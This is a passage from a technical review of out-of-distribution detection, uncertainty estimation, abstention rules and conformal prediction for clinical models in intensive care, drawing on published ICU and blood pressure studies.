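Ulmer and colleagues published one of the first broad comparisons in 2020. They tested whether detectors could recognize whole groups of patients as unfamiliar, as well as single inputs multiplied by large factors. Using 21,139 stays from the Boston hospital and 38,072 from eICU, they trained models to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of a stay. With help from medical professionals, they chose patient groups that could plausibly be new to a model. These included newborns, patients of one sex or ethnic group, elective or emergency admissions, and patients with diagnoses such as epilepsy or kidney failure. They removed one group at a time from the training data and treated it as out-of-distribution (OOD).

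The methods detected only the newborns as unfamiliar, and newborns also had the highest share of inputs whose averages differed significantly from those of the other patients. All the methods failed on every other group, although the autoencoder and PPCA failed less badly than the scores based on the predictor's uncertainty.

Two groups can differ significantly in many inputs and still be hard to tell apart patient by patient. Suppose elective patients have an average heart rate 5 beats a minute lower than everyone else, with a standard deviation of 15 in both groups. With thousands of patients, the difference would be easy to detect with a statistical test, but heart rate alone would separate the groups with an AUROC of only 0.59. When Ulmer and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map of the eICU patients, the elective admissions were scattered among the others.

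The result for emergency admissions in Boston is more worrying. The detectors were barely better than guessing at flagging these patients as unfamiliar, yet the models predicted their deaths with an AUROC of only 0.71 to 0.74, compared with about 0.85 for most models on the general population. Emergency patients may be harder for any model to predict, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole gap. Still, a hospital using a model trained only on elective patients would have received worse predictions without reliable warning.

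In 2021, Zadorozhny and colleagues got much better results on records from Amsterdam. Their predictor estimates the risk that a patient will die or return to intensive care after discharge, so the familiar patients were those on the last day of their stay. The team tested six detectors that model the measurements directly on patients for whom nobody should run the predictor. A normalizing flow recognized patients four or five days away from discharge as unfamiliar almost perfectly. It reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98 on patients receiving drugs to support their heart or blood pressure, and more than 0.90 on patients with confirmed or suspected COVID-19. On the confirmed COVID-19 patients, the autoencoder and PPCA scored above 0.70.

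Most of these groups are much sicker than people about to leave intensive care, so a detector that measured only severity of illness would also have scored well. Consistent with this explanation, most of the detectors detected patients who had died in the unit more easily than patients who had moved to another hospital's ICU. A detector that measured only severity could still stop staff from running a discharge model too early. The results are weaker evidence that these detectors would recognize an unfamiliar patient who isn't sicker.

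The procedure that Zadorozhny and colleagues propose may matter more than their test results. They advise developers to build three kinds of test group from a hospital's own records: patients outside fixed criteria such as age, patients outside criteria that change during a stay, such as treatment, and patients with a new or rare disease. If the training data already excluded a group, developers can test the detector on it directly. Otherwise, they remove the group from the training data and retrain the detector. Clinicians then check that the inputs behind the highest scores make medical sense. Speed also matters if each flag needs an explanation, and the autoencoder and PPCA scored and explained a case almost 30 times faster than the other methods.

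### What the 2023 benchmark found

The comparison of 24 methods by Azizmalayeri and colleagues is much larger. It covers 54,826 patients from eICU and 18,180 from MIMIC-IV, a newer release of the Boston records. All stayed in intensive care for at least 48 hours. The team excluded patients with missing values in the chosen inputs, so the data are cleaner than what a bedside monitor receives.

Seven of the methods model the measurements directly. The other 17 are post-hoc detectors, which developers add to a predictor after training it. The team attached each of these 17 to three types of network trained to predict death in hospital: a plain network; a ResNet, which has shortcut connections between its layers; and a transformer, which accounts for how the inputs relate to one another. This made 58 combinations in total, and the team ran each main test five times.

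In the far-OOD tests, the unfamiliar patients came from the other database. In the near-OOD tests, the team split one database by a known characteristic, such as age, and trained on one part. The table gives AUROCs for some of the combinations.

| Detector | Boston patients, after training on eICU | eICU patients, after training on Boston | Aged 70 or younger (eICU) | Aged 70 or younger (Boston) | Other ethnic groups (eICU) | Other care units (Boston) |
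|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.965 | 0.998 | 0.500 | 0.568 | 0.551 | 0.794 |
| PPCA | 0.967 | 0.998 | 0.513 | 0.568 | 0.591 | 0.751 |
| Normalizing flow | 1.000 | 0.874 | 0.497 | 0.516 | 0.611 | 0.318 |
| Mahalanobis distance, ResNet | 0.969 | 0.997 | 0.516 | 0.554 | 0.584 | 0.740 |
| Nearest neighbors, ResNet | 0.912 | 0.930 | 0.501 | 0.543 | 0.592 | 0.577 |
| Highest class probability, plain network | 0.512 | 0.134 | 0.463 | 0.524 | 0.471 | 0.660 |
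| Highest class probability, transformer | 0.743 | 0.661 | 0.481 | 0.534 | 0.484 | 0.776 |

Several detectors recognized patients from the other database almost perfectly. But when the training data contained only patients over 70, no combination recognized younger patients with an AUROC above 0.517 in eICU or 0.570 in Boston. Splitting the patients by sex gave similar results. With the threshold set to classify 95% of one group correctly, the autoencoder misclassified 17.5% and 0.2% of the other group in the two cross-database tests. In the age tests, it misclassified 94.3% and 90.7%, compared with 95% for guessing.

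These tests use age as a stand-in for differences that nobody has recorded. Hospitals already record age, so they don't need a novelty score to find patients under 70. The vital signs of a 65-year-old may also be so similar to those of a 75-year-old that there is nothing to detect, in which case an AUROC of 0.5 does not mean the method failed.

That explanation does not apply to the corrupted records, because Azizmalayeri and colleagues changed them deliberately. When they multiplied one input by 10, the autoencoder detected the change with an AUROC of only 0.805 in eICU and 0.764 in Boston. The best method, which compares the density of the data around a patient with the density around that patient's neighbors, reached 0.844 and 0.784. Even when the input was multiplied by 1,000, the autoencoder reached only 0.900 and 0.866. Values at or near zero may partly explain these limits, since multiplication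 hardly changes them.

The normalizing flow had the most erratic results. It scored perfectly in one far-OOD test, but in the care-unit test it scored 0.318, the lowest of all 58 combinations. The training patients in that test came from the cardiovascular unit, and the flow rated patients from other units as more familiar than new patients from the cardiovascular unit. A developer could fix this by reversing the score, but would need labeled examples to learn that it was backwards. The flow had been the best detector in Amsterdam, so the best method at one hospital can do worse than chance at another.

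Some results also varied between training runs. An autoencoder variant designed for mixed data types averaged 0.791 in the care-unit test, but the standard deviation across the five runs was 0.134, so a hospital that trained it only once could have ended up with a good detector or a poor one.

The choice of network mattered most for scores based on the predictor's output. When the score was the highest class probability, the plain network trained in Boston ranked eICU patients as more familiar than Boston patients, with an AUROC of 0.134. With the transformer, the AUROC was 0.661, and none of the transformer's detectors fell below 0.5 in the far-OOD tests. But in a toy example with two inputs, the transformer's confidence still grew in some directions away from the data. The Mahalanobis distance worked best on the ResNet, even though the transformer predicted death more accurately (AUROC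 0.891 against 0.879 in eICU), so the best predictor is not necessarily the best base for a detector.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues attribute the weak near-OOD results in eICU partly to the diversity of its many hospitals. Rockenschaub and colleagues found that training ICU models on combined databases often made them transfer better, but with a wider range of patients in the training data, fewer patients look unusual.

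### Another hospital is not automatically unfamiliar

The near-perfect detection of patients from another database may be largely due to differences in how often measurements are recorded. In the benchmark, as in the study by Ulmer and colleagues, the inputs include measurement counts. *Clinical-Grade Blood Pressure Prediction in ICU Settings* (Azam and Singh, 2025) gives typical intervals of 15 minutes in the older Boston database and five minutes in eICU, which amount to 192 and 576 measurements over 48 hours. A program could tell such records apart by these counts alone, without using the blood pressure values.

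Ulmer and colleagues found that the Boston and eICU patients formed two almost completely separate clusters when plotted together. Yet models trained on one database predicted death well in the other. Two of the predictor-based methods did recognize eICU patients as unfamiliar after training on the Boston data, but they failed when the databases were swapped, so Ulmer and colleagues attributed the success to quirks of the training data.

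More practically, a hospital can be defined as unfamiliar if training on its own data would improve the model. Spathis and Hyland (2022), in *Looking for Out-of-Distribution Environments in Critical Care*, tested this within eICU by leaving out one hospital at a time. When they added data from the hospitals that seemed out-of-distribution to the training set, performance at those hospitals did not improve. If the relation between measurements and outcomes had been different there, the added examples should have helped. A model can also do badly at a hospital because its patients' outcomes are hard for any model to predict, or because its records lack useful information, and neither makes the hospital unfamiliar in this sense.

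By the same test, the Chinese children's hospital that Londschien and colleagues studied was clearly unfamiliar, since a small sample of its own patients was as useful as the large, mostly adult databases. So a new hospital may or may not be OOD.

Developers can try to remove differences in measurement before they compute a novelty score. The method in *STREAM* (2026) sorts ICU patients into five physiological states learned from eICU. Before using it on 84,517 patients in Boston, the researchers had to align the two databases quantile by quantile, so that the median value in one matched the median in the other, and likewise for the other ranks. This corrects for a laboratory whose results all run high, but if a hospital's patients have higher lactate because they are sicker, it also makes them look like ordinary patients.

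### Are the flagged patients the ones the model gets wrong?

Detecting unfamiliar patients is a separate goal from detecting wrong predictions, as the 2020 study shows. The models predicted deaths well among patients from the other database, even though those patients looked very different. Their predictions were worse for emergency patients, who did not look different. A hospital that used such a detector to decide which predictions to withhold would therefore lose good predictions for the first group while still using the poor ones for emergency patients.

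Avati, Seneviratne and colleagues (2021) built an earlier benchmark, *BEDS-Bench*, to test how predictors perform on unfamiliar patients. They trained models on adults, children or newborns, on one sex, or on one age band, and tested them on the groups left out. The adults and newborns came from Boston, and the children from a hospital in Zhejiang. The models predicted death in hospital and whether a stay would last at least three or seven more days. All the algorithms generalized poorly overall.

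*BEDS-Bench* also sets out how a safe model should behave on unfamiliar patients. Its AUROC may fall, but not below 0.5. Its probabilities should stay calibrated, and it should become less confident if it becomes less accurate. A model that still works well on an unfamiliar group therefore doesn't need to become less confident, and may even be right to become more confident. For example, only about 0.5% of the Boston newborns died, so a model that correctly predicts very low risks for them will be more confident about them than about adults.

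A more recent doctoral thesis, *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI* (Azizmalayeri, 2026), reports that predictions got worse for OOD patients in two applications, ICU benchmarking and fall prediction. In ICU benchmarking, a registry compares the number of deaths in each unit with the number a model predicts for its patients, so errors that matter little for any one patient can distort the assessment of a whole unit.

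Suppose a unit treats 1,000 patients and the model predicts a 10% risk of death for each, or 100 deaths in total. The prediction is accurate for 900 familiar patients, of whom 90 die. The other 100 have a condition that was rare in the training data, and 25 of them die even with excellent care. The unit records 115 deaths against 100 expected, and appears to be 15% worse than average. Flagging those 100 patients would let the registry trace the excess deaths to them, though it would not correct their predicted risks.

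Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) use novelty scores to interpret such results in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, a study that corresponds to one of the thesis chapters. They train an autoencoder on patients from the site where the predictor was developed. They then use its reconstruction error to divide another site's patients into those who resemble the development patients and those who don't, and measure the predictor's performance in each group. The new site needs only the autoencoder, so nobody has to share the original records.

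The method was tested on Dutch registry data, using a model that predicts death after catheter-based heart valve replacement. The model's performance varied substantially with how similar patients were to those it was developed on. In several settings, it performed poorly overall but did as well for some groups as it had in the development data. In others, acceptable overall performance hid clinically relevant failures in particular groups. These were heart valve patients rather than a general ICU population, but average performance in a new ICU could hide similar differences between groups.

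The comparison also points to a kind of error that no novelty score based on measurements can detect. A model may do badly on patients who closely resemble the training patients because the same measurements now go with a different outcome. For example, a new treatment might halve the death rate for a condition without changing how patients look when they arrive. The model would then overestimate their risk, but they would all look familiar, so the error could be found only from their later outcomes.

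A predictor's own uncertainty can be a better sign of errors than of unfamiliar patients. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Predictions for Safer Health AI Performance* (2025) tested this on Mexican COVID-19 records, using a network that the researchers updated every quarter. They measured uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout and flagged any case above the 95th percentile of training-period values. The flagged cases included most of the errors, and performance on the unflagged cases hardly changed over time.

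Dropout was among the methods that failed to recognize left-out ICU groups in 2020, but it can still catch many errors on ambiguous patients. Predicted probabilities tend to vary most from run to run when they are near 0.5, where mistakes are also most common. Catching most errors is also much more impressive if the method flags 5% of cases than if it flags 40%.

Unfamiliar patients in intensive care may also be the ones in most danger. *STREAM* measured how much of their stay patients spent inside the boundaries of the five learned states. Among Boston patients who spent at most 10% of the time inside, 33.5% died in intensive care, compared with 3.2% of those who spent at least 90% inside. Zadorozhny and colleagues had warned of this overlap between unfamiliarity and risk. The score could serve as a warning in its own right instead of silencing the monitor for such patients, since here it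 identified high-risk patients without any prediction of death.

### Blood pressure estimates at new hospitals

All the ICU tests above use data that summarize a stay as a row of numbers. Some monitors use continuous signals instead, and can output a measurement rather than a risk. For example, blood pressure can be estimated from photoplethysmography, the pulse trace that a clip records by shining light into a finger. A network that estimates pressure from the shape of each pulse could replace a cuff that measures only every few minutes. Its output is a number in mmHg with a margin of error, so a researcher can check whether the margin grows as much as the actual error.

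Moulaeifard, Bench and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift*, did this with networks trained on about 417,000 ten-second recordings from surgical patients. They tested the networks on other patients from the same source and on four external datasets. Two of these came from intensive care in Boston. The third contained laboratory recordings of 40 mostly healthy people, and the fourth contained 2.1-second recordings from 218 people with cardiovascular disease.

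The study compared deep ensembles of five networks with single networks that used Monte Carlo dropout. Some networks predicted only a pressure, and others also learned to estimate the prediction's likely error. The researchers then recalibrated the margins of error on a separate set of 45 patients from the training source. Conformal prediction, for example, widened or narrowed the margins until they contained the true pressure as often as intended in those patients.

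The margins were judged by the Winkler score, which is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the true value falls outside it. Lower scores are better. For a 95% interval, the penalty is 40 times the distance between the true value and the nearest end of the interval. An interval from 100 to 140 mmHg scores 40 if the true pressure is 130, and 440 if it is 150. The table gives the best results for systolic pressure, with the Winkler score averaged over 68% and 95% intervals.

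| Test data | Lowest average error (mmHg) | Method | Lowest interval score (mmHg) | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 12.2 | Ensemble | 62 | Ensemble |
| Mostly healthy people in a laboratory | 10.7 | Dropout | 58 | Dropout |
| People with cardiovascular disease | 16.8 | Ensemble | 89 | Ensemble |
| Intensive care, 1,195 patients | 17.4 | Dropout | 98 | Dropout |
| Intensive care, 10,793 patients | 18.8 | Ensemble | 106 | Ensemble |

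All five of the best interval scores came from networks that estimated their own margins of error and then went through conformal recalibration. Even so, the scores on the two intensive care datasets were at least 57% worse than on the dataset used for training. The researchers conclude that ensembles were generally more robust than dropout. For systolic pressure, however, dropout clearly did better on the laboratory recordings, and the difference in average error between the best ensemble and the best dropout network was within statistical uncertainty for the smaller intensive care dataset and for the people with cardiovascular disease.

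The margins failed most clearly for networks without dropout or an ensemble. On familiar patients, their average predicted uncertainty was 10.9 mmHg and their average error was 12.8 mmHg. On the people with cardiovascular disease, the predicted uncertainty rose by 15%, to 12.6 mmHg, while the error rose by 51%, to 19.3 mmHg. Ignoring the signal and always answering 115 mmHg, the average in the training data, would also give an average error of about 19 mmHg if these people's pressures followed a bell curve.

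The ensemble gave a much stronger warning on the same recordings. Disagreement among its networks rose from 4.0 to 10.7 mmHg, so a limit on disagreement could have flagged many of them. A simpler check of recording length would also have worked, because every recording was much shorter than those in the training data.

Recalibration made the biggest difference for networks that produced only a pressure. With dropout, these networks gave intervals that were far too narrow. In one configuration, conformal prediction improved the score of their 95% intervals on familiar patients from 403 to 82. Recalibration also usually helped on the external datasets, even though the conformal guarantee no longer applied. But for one type of ensemble, it made the intervals substantially worse on the people with cardiovascular disease. A hospital therefore needs some true pressures from its own patients to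 check whether the correction still works.

Azam and Singh estimated blood pressure from ICU records instead of waveforms. They trained an ensemble of decision-tree models on 889 Boston patients and tested it on 378 from eICU. The typical error in systolic pressure rose by 30%, from 6.0 to 7.8 mmHg. They also computed 80% prediction intervals and proposed that staff continue standard monitoring if the interval was narrower than 15 mmHg, and fall back to checking the pressure by hand if it was wider than 30. Only 4.4% of intervals were that wide.

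These errors can't be fairly compared with the larger errors of the pulse-signal networks, because the model was given each patient's blood pressure category. Azam and Singh tried to remove inputs that might give away the answer by searching the input names for certain words. The search missed the category, which turned out to have by far the most influence on the systolic estimate. A model given a category of 120 to 139 can estimate 130 and never be wrong by more than 10. A hospital can therefore learn little from the 30% increase about patients whose pressure nobody has measured.

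The model performed worst on low blood pressure, the most dangerous case. Only eight of the 889 Boston patients had a systolic pressure below 90 mmHg, and none of their estimates came within 5 mmHg of the true value. Azam and Singh report that the model detected no cases of low pressure in the external test. Overall, the intervals still contained the true systolic pressure 80.3% of the time, almost exactly as intended. Missing all eight patients would have lowered that figure by less than one percentage point, because they make up only 0.9% of the Boston group.

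## How does a model decide when to abstain?

Azam and Singh's 30 mmHg limit for checking a patient's blood pressure by hand is a compromise, because a lower limit would catch more bad estimates but give busy staff more patients to check. Under the oldest rule for abstaining, a model should abstain when the expected harm from a possible error is greater than the burden of a clinician's review.

### Weighing an error against a review

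The rule comes from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) and is called Chow's rule after the paper's author. In its simplest form, a correct answer has no penalty, an error has a penalty of 1, and a review has a penalty of some fraction c. For an event with probability p, the expected penalty is 1 − p for answering "yes" and p for answering "no". As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out, the model should answer "yes" if p is above 1 − c, "no" if p is below c, and abstain in between. With c = 0.2, it answers only when the probability is below 20% or above 80%.

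In intensive care, missing a deterioration is much worse than raising a false alarm, so the two errors need separate penalties. Suppose a hospital sets these penalties, in minutes of staff time, at 200 for a missed deterioration and 10 for a false alarm, and adds a penalty of 8 for a review. The table shows the expected penalty for each choice. The first three risks in it are the 67-year-old woman's scores at ten, two and four o'clock.

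| Risk | No alarm | Alarm | Review | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6.0 | 9.7 | 8.0 | No alarm |
| 9% | 18.0 | 9.1 | 8.0 | Review |
| 17% | 34.0 | 8.3 | 8.0 | Review |
| 25% | 50.0 | 7.5 | 8.0 | Alarm |

Review has the lowest expected loss when the predicted risk is between 8/200 = 4% and 1 − 8/10 = 20%. If a review took more than about 9.5 minutes, it would never have the lowest expected loss, so the model should never abstain.

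The calculation also assumes that the reviewing clinician is always right. If clinicians miss one in 20 of the deteriorations they review, the expected loss from a review is 8 + 10p minutes, and the upper limit falls from 20% to 10%. The model should then sound the alarm at 17% instead of asking for a review.

Hospitals rarely have numbers for these costs. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that the costs are usually unknown, and that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which is impossible in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that errors in the probabilities worsen the trade-off between misclassifying and abstaining, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

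Chow's rule also assumes the model's probability is correct, so if a model trained on adults gives the two-year-old a sepsis risk of 3%, the rule's output is "no alarm". *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes rejecting ambiguous cases from rejecting novel ones, and Chow's rule does only the first.

A novelty check can run as a separate filter in front of the model, so a hospital can add one to a model it already uses. But the filter has no access to the model's output and cannot learn where the model tends to be wrong. A check based on the model's output can catch ambiguous cases, but it depends on how reliable the model's confidence estimates are. A hospital can use both.

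### Error rate and answer rate

Developers who can't quantify the harm of an error can instead choose the highest error rate they will accept and let the model abstain as often as needed to stay within that limit. According to Kompa and colleagues, either kind of rule can be converted into the other.

Developers use a curve to show the trade-off between answering for more patients and making fewer errors. They rank the test patients from the most to the least confident prediction, let the model answer for the first 10%, then the first 20% and so on, and plot the error rate among answered patients against the percentage answered. If the confidence score is useful, the curve starts low and rises to the model's error rate across all patients at 100%. The curve is flat if confidence is unrelated to accuracy.

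Abstaining can lower a model's error rate without making the model more accurate for any patient. Suppose it makes errors on 5% of 900 easy patients and 30% of 100 hard ones, for a total of 75 errors in 1,000 patients, or 7.5%. If it abstains on all the hard patients, its error rate falls to 5%, but it still makes the same 45 errors on the easy ones. A clinician now has to assess the other 100 patients and may also find them hard.

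The effect can be worse when events are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients deteriorate, 40 of them among the 200 with the highest predicted risk. A model that abstains on those 200 and predicts "stable" for everyone else identifies no deteriorations, yet it is wrong for only 10 of the remaining 800 patients, an error rate of 1.25%.

Abdulai, Storm and Ehrlich (2025), in *I don't know*, measured the trade-off on 56,000 emergency visits. They used conformal prediction to add the answer "Don't know" to a model that predicts at triage where patients will go next. When the model gave this answer for 4.9% of patients, its sensitivity was 0.74 and its specificity (the share of negative cases it classed correctly) was 0.95. When it did so for 34.5%, sensitivity rose to 0.88 and specificity to 0.99.

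These figures cover only the patients who got an answer. If the model abstained equally often on positive and negative cases, the share of all positive cases it correctly identified fell from about 70% to 58%. Models can therefore be compared fairly only at the same answer rate, and a study should also report what happened to the patients without an answer.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

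Conformal prediction also starts from an acceptable error rate, but it doesn't need the model's probabilities to be correct. Developers set aside reference patients whose outcomes are known and whose data they did not use for training. They then choose a nonconformity score, which measures how badly an outcome fits a patient. A common choice is 1 minus the probability the model gives that outcome. They calculate this score for each reference patient's actual outcome.

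For a new patient, the program tries out every possible outcome in turn. Suppose the model puts the risk of death at 30%. The outcome "dies" then has a nonconformity score of 0.70, and "survives" has one of 0.30. The program compares each with the reference scores and computes a p-value:

p = (number of reference scores at least as high + 1) / (number of reference cases + 1)

Suppose there are 19 reference scores, and only one is 0.70 or higher. The p-value for "dies" is (1 + 1)/(19 + 1) = 0.10. If six are 0.30 or higher, the p-value for "survives" is (6 + 1)/(19 + 1) = 0.35. The added 1s count the new patient, who is ranked as part of a group of 20.

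The prediction set contains every outcome whose p-value is above the accepted error rate:

| Accepted error rate | Prediction set | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Dies, survives | Abstain |
| 10% | Survives | Answer |
| 40% | Neither | Abstain |

A set with both outcomes means that the model can't rule out either, and an empty set means that neither fits well enough. With only 19 reference cases, no p-value can be below 1/20, so at an accepted error rate of 1% every set would contain both outcomes and the model would never answer. To answer at that error rate, it needs at least 99 reference cases.

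With this nonconformity score, an empty set usually indicates an ambiguous patient rather than an unfamiliar one. If all patients share one set of reference scores, the program accepts "survives" when the risk of death is low enough and "dies" when it is high enough, so it can reject both only when the risk is near 50%.

Developers can look for unfamiliar patients by using a novelty score as the nonconformity score and flagging anyone with a low p-value. The sepsis model COMPOSER uses such conformal tests, and researchers have also proposed conformal limits for treatment advice. With a cut-off of 5%, the test flags at most 5% of familiar patients on average, but it does not guarantee that unfamiliar patients will be flagged. The same is true of any threshold set only on familiar patients. For example, the autoencoder that missed more than 90% of the patients aged 70 or younger in the ICU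 benchmark could still have met this 5% limit.

### What the guarantee covers

For an accepted error rate α, the guarantee is

P(the true outcome is in the prediction set) ≥ 1 − α

If the new patient and the 19 reference patients could have come in any order, the new patient is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks. The new patient's true outcome gets a p-value of 0.10 or less only if its score is one of the two highest, and the chance of that is at most 2/20. This argument relies only on the ranking, so it holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model will produce more sets with both outcomes.

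The guarantee holds on average across patients. Kompa and colleagues compare it to telling a patient the average five-year survival for their type of cancer, rather than their own chances. They note that a guarantee for each patient is impossible in general.

In *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, You, Ou and colleagues (2026) show that a model's prediction sets can come close to their target error rate overall yet be wrong for most patients who die. They predicted death in hospital from first-day data on 106,488 eICU patients at 82 hospitals, with separate hospitals for training, reference cases and testing. With an accepted error rate of 10%, the sets from a decision-tree model contained the true outcome for 89.5% of all patients, 97.1% of survivors and only 15.5% of those who died.

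Because only 8% to 11% of the test patients died, nearly all of the errors a model is allowed can fall on those patients. A program that predicted survival for every patient would have been right for 89% to 92% of them.

Ranking patients well doesn't prevent this. In a closely related version, the researchers multiplied every predicted odds of death by four or by a quarter and recomputed the thresholds. The AUROC didn't change, and overall coverage (the share of sets containing the true outcome) stayed between 89% and 90%, but coverage of deaths was 59.3% in one case and 2.4% in the other.

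The coverage target is also met only on average over possible sets of reference cases, and a hospital has only one set. For a 90% target, the true coverage has a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points with 19 reference cases and just under 1 point with 1,000, according to a formula from You and colleagues.

A set containing both outcomes also counts as correct under the guarantee. If 40% of patients get such a set and the overall error rate is 10%, the error rate among patients who get an answer is 10/60, or about 17%.

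All of this depends on exchangeability. Hourly scores violate it even within one hospital, because a patient's score at three o'clock closely resembles the one at two. *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* makes the same point about repeated coughs from one person and warns that treating them as independent can give misleading coverage.

Coverage can fall far below its target when a model is used at a different hospital. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), models for chronic kidney disease had a coverage target of 90%, meaning that their prediction sets should contain the true answer for 90% of patients. On the Boston records, the sets contained it for only 22% to 25%. Two of the models gave a single answer for at least 99% of patients, and about three quarters of those answers were wrong. The paper recommends monitoring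 coverage as an immediate signal of distribution shift, but measuring coverage requires the true diagnoses, which a hospital may learn late or never.

### Separate groups, weights and running corrections

Several versions of the method address these limits, but each makes its own assumptions. Class-wise, or Mondrian, conformal prediction keeps a separate reference group for each outcome. To test whether "dies" fits a new patient, the program compares the patient only with reference patients who died. This limits the error rate within each outcome, provided that new patients with that outcome are exchangeable with the reference patients who had it.

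Developers can also group patients by predicted risk, or by risk and outcome together. You and colleagues compared these options using the same eICU model:

| Reference groups | Coverage of deaths | Coverage of deaths in the lowest-risk third | Patients without a single answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 0% | 4.8% |
| By predicted risk | 51.2% | 0% | 13.8% |
| By outcome | 90.3% | 0% | 24.6% |
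| By risk and outcome | 90.8% | 91.6% | 63.7% |

Grouping by outcome fixes the average for deaths but still misses every death among the patients with the lowest predicted risk. A warning would be most useful for these deaths, since staff probably don't expect them. Grouping by both outcome and predicted risk covers them too, but the model then makes predictions for barely a third of patients. The finer groups are also small, with only 18 to 35 deaths in the lowest-risk third of each set of more than 10,000 reference patients.

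You et al. propose grouping patients by whether a particular measurement, such as urine output, was recorded. Compared with using a single reference group, this reduced the larger of the two groups' coverage errors in all six tests, by a median of 1.9 percentage points. When they analyzed eICU hospitals one at a time, the improvement was smaller for two of the three models, and for the third, grouping increased the error.

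In their example, one hospital has coverage of 80% for patients with the measurement and 100% for those without, and a second, equally large hospital has the reverse. Each group then has 90% coverage across the two hospitals, but neither hospital has 90% coverage for either group.

Weighted conformal prediction is meant for a new hospital with a different mix of patients. If 20% of the reference patients are over 80 but 40% of the new hospital's patients are, each reference patient over 80 counts as two and each younger one as three quarters. This restores the guarantee if the weights are right and patients with the same measurements still have the same chance of each outcome. A new treatment that changes who survives would break the second condition. Weighting also can't restore the guarantee for children if the reference cases include none.

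You et al. tested a basic form that used only whether one measurement had been recorded. For the decision-tree model, the coverage error on the selected groups stayed at 2.9 points in eICU and fell from 6.0 to 4.8 points between care units in Boston.

Adaptive conformal prediction corrects itself as outcomes become known. After each patient, the program updates its working error rate:

new rate = old rate + γ × (target − error)

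Here error is 1 if the last set missed the true outcome and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.9 percentage points, which makes later sets larger, and a correct set raises it by 0.1 percentage points. Over a long run, about one in ten sets misses the true outcome, even if the patients change.

This version does not require exchangeability, but it does need prompt and reliable outcomes. Outcomes may be late, because a patient can die weeks after the prediction, or misleading, because treatment after an alarm can prevent the event that the model predicted. The long-run average can also include a bad month if better months balance it.

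### Predicting death from sepsis

In *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor to Predict Sepsis Mortality*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested the class-wise version on patients with sepsis. Their decision-tree model uses 103 inputs from the first day in intensive care to predict death in hospital. They used 13,397 Boston patients for training and 3,349 as reference cases, then tested the model on 4,187 others from Boston and 10,362 from eICU. The model had an AUROC of 0.858 in Boston and 0.800 in eICU. The table gives the results for an accepted error rate of 10%.

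| | Boston | eICU |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 2,520 (60.2%) | 5,137 (49.6%) |
| Wrong answer | 438 (10.5%) | 1,221 (11.8%) |
| Both outcomes, sent for review | 1,229 (29.4%) | 4,004 (38.6%) |
| Errors of the same model without abstention | 1,449 (34.6%) | 4,540 (43.8%) |

The error rates use all patients as the denominator. Among patients who received an answer, 14.8% in Boston and 19.2% in eICU received the wrong one. In eICU, 16.9% of these patients died, so answering "survives" for each patient would have produced fewer errors but missed every death.

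The drop from 34.6% to 10.5% depends on how Yang and colleagues set up the comparison. They set the alarm threshold of the model without abstention so that it missed the same share of deaths as the conformal version, 11.1% in Boston and 12.7% in eICU, so the whole difference is in false alarms. In Boston, the model without abstention wrongly predicted death for 1,372 survivors, and the conformal version did so for 361. But the conformal version also sent 1,012 survivors for review, which the study does not count as errors.

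The two versions flag almost the same number of patients. In Boston, the conformal version predicted death for 758 patients and sent 1,229 for review, a total of 1,987. The ordinary model raised an alarm for 1,986. In eICU, the totals are 5,853 and 5,849. The totals are so close because both versions leave a patient unflagged only if the predicted risk is below a cut-off, and matching the versions on missed deaths makes the two cut-offs practically the same.

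Abstaining is useful because it splits these patients into two groups with different death rates. In Boston, 52% of those predicted to die did die, compared with 18% of those sent for review. In eICU, the figures were 46% and 17%. Staff could first see the patients predicted to die. An ordinary model with two alarm levels could make the same split, although its developers would need another way to choose the levels.

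The study offers little evidence that the method detects unfamiliar patients. Although 93 of the 103 inputs differed significantly between the databases, no patient in either group got an empty set. The share sent for review did rise in eICU, which is a useful warning at the level of a whole hospital. The error rate in eICU was 11.8%, slightly above the accepted 10%.

This overshoot is modest, given that Yang and colleagues identified sepsis by clinical criteria in Boston and by admission diagnosis in eICU. They also used the reference cases to tune the model, which weakens the guarantee even in Boston. *Enhancing Patient Selection in Sepsis Clinical Trials Design* reports a similar test with an accepted error rate of 25% for persistently ill patients. The observed error rate was 23.5% on internal data and 31% on external data.

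### A model whose parts can abstain

A model can also withhold only the part of its prediction that depends on a missing measurement. Conroy, Eshelman and colleagues (2015) built such a model in *A dynamic ensemble approach to robust classification* for hemodynamic instability, in which the circulation no longer reliably supplies the organs with blood. They had no direct record of instability, so they counted patients as unstable if staff gave them drugs to support the circulation, large volumes of fluid or a substantial blood transfusion. The data covered 57 inputs from 40,883 patients at 25 hospitals.

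The model consists of many small classifiers, each of which compares one measurement with a threshold. Each classifier votes +1 for unstable or −1 for stable, or abstains by returning 0 if its measurement is missing. The model adds up the votes, giving more weight to the more accurate classifiers, and then adds a constant that reflects how common instability is.

A second stage of training adjusts the weights according to what is missing. The weight for measurement j is multiplied by

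aⱼ = 1 + Σₖ sⱼₖ × mₖ

where mₖ is 1 if measurement k is missing and 0 otherwise, and training determines the adjustments sⱼₖ. For example, lactate was missing from 82.7% of the six-hour periods in the data. In those cases, the model mainly adjusts the weights for carbon dioxide in arterial blood and for a liver enzyme, both of which carry related information.

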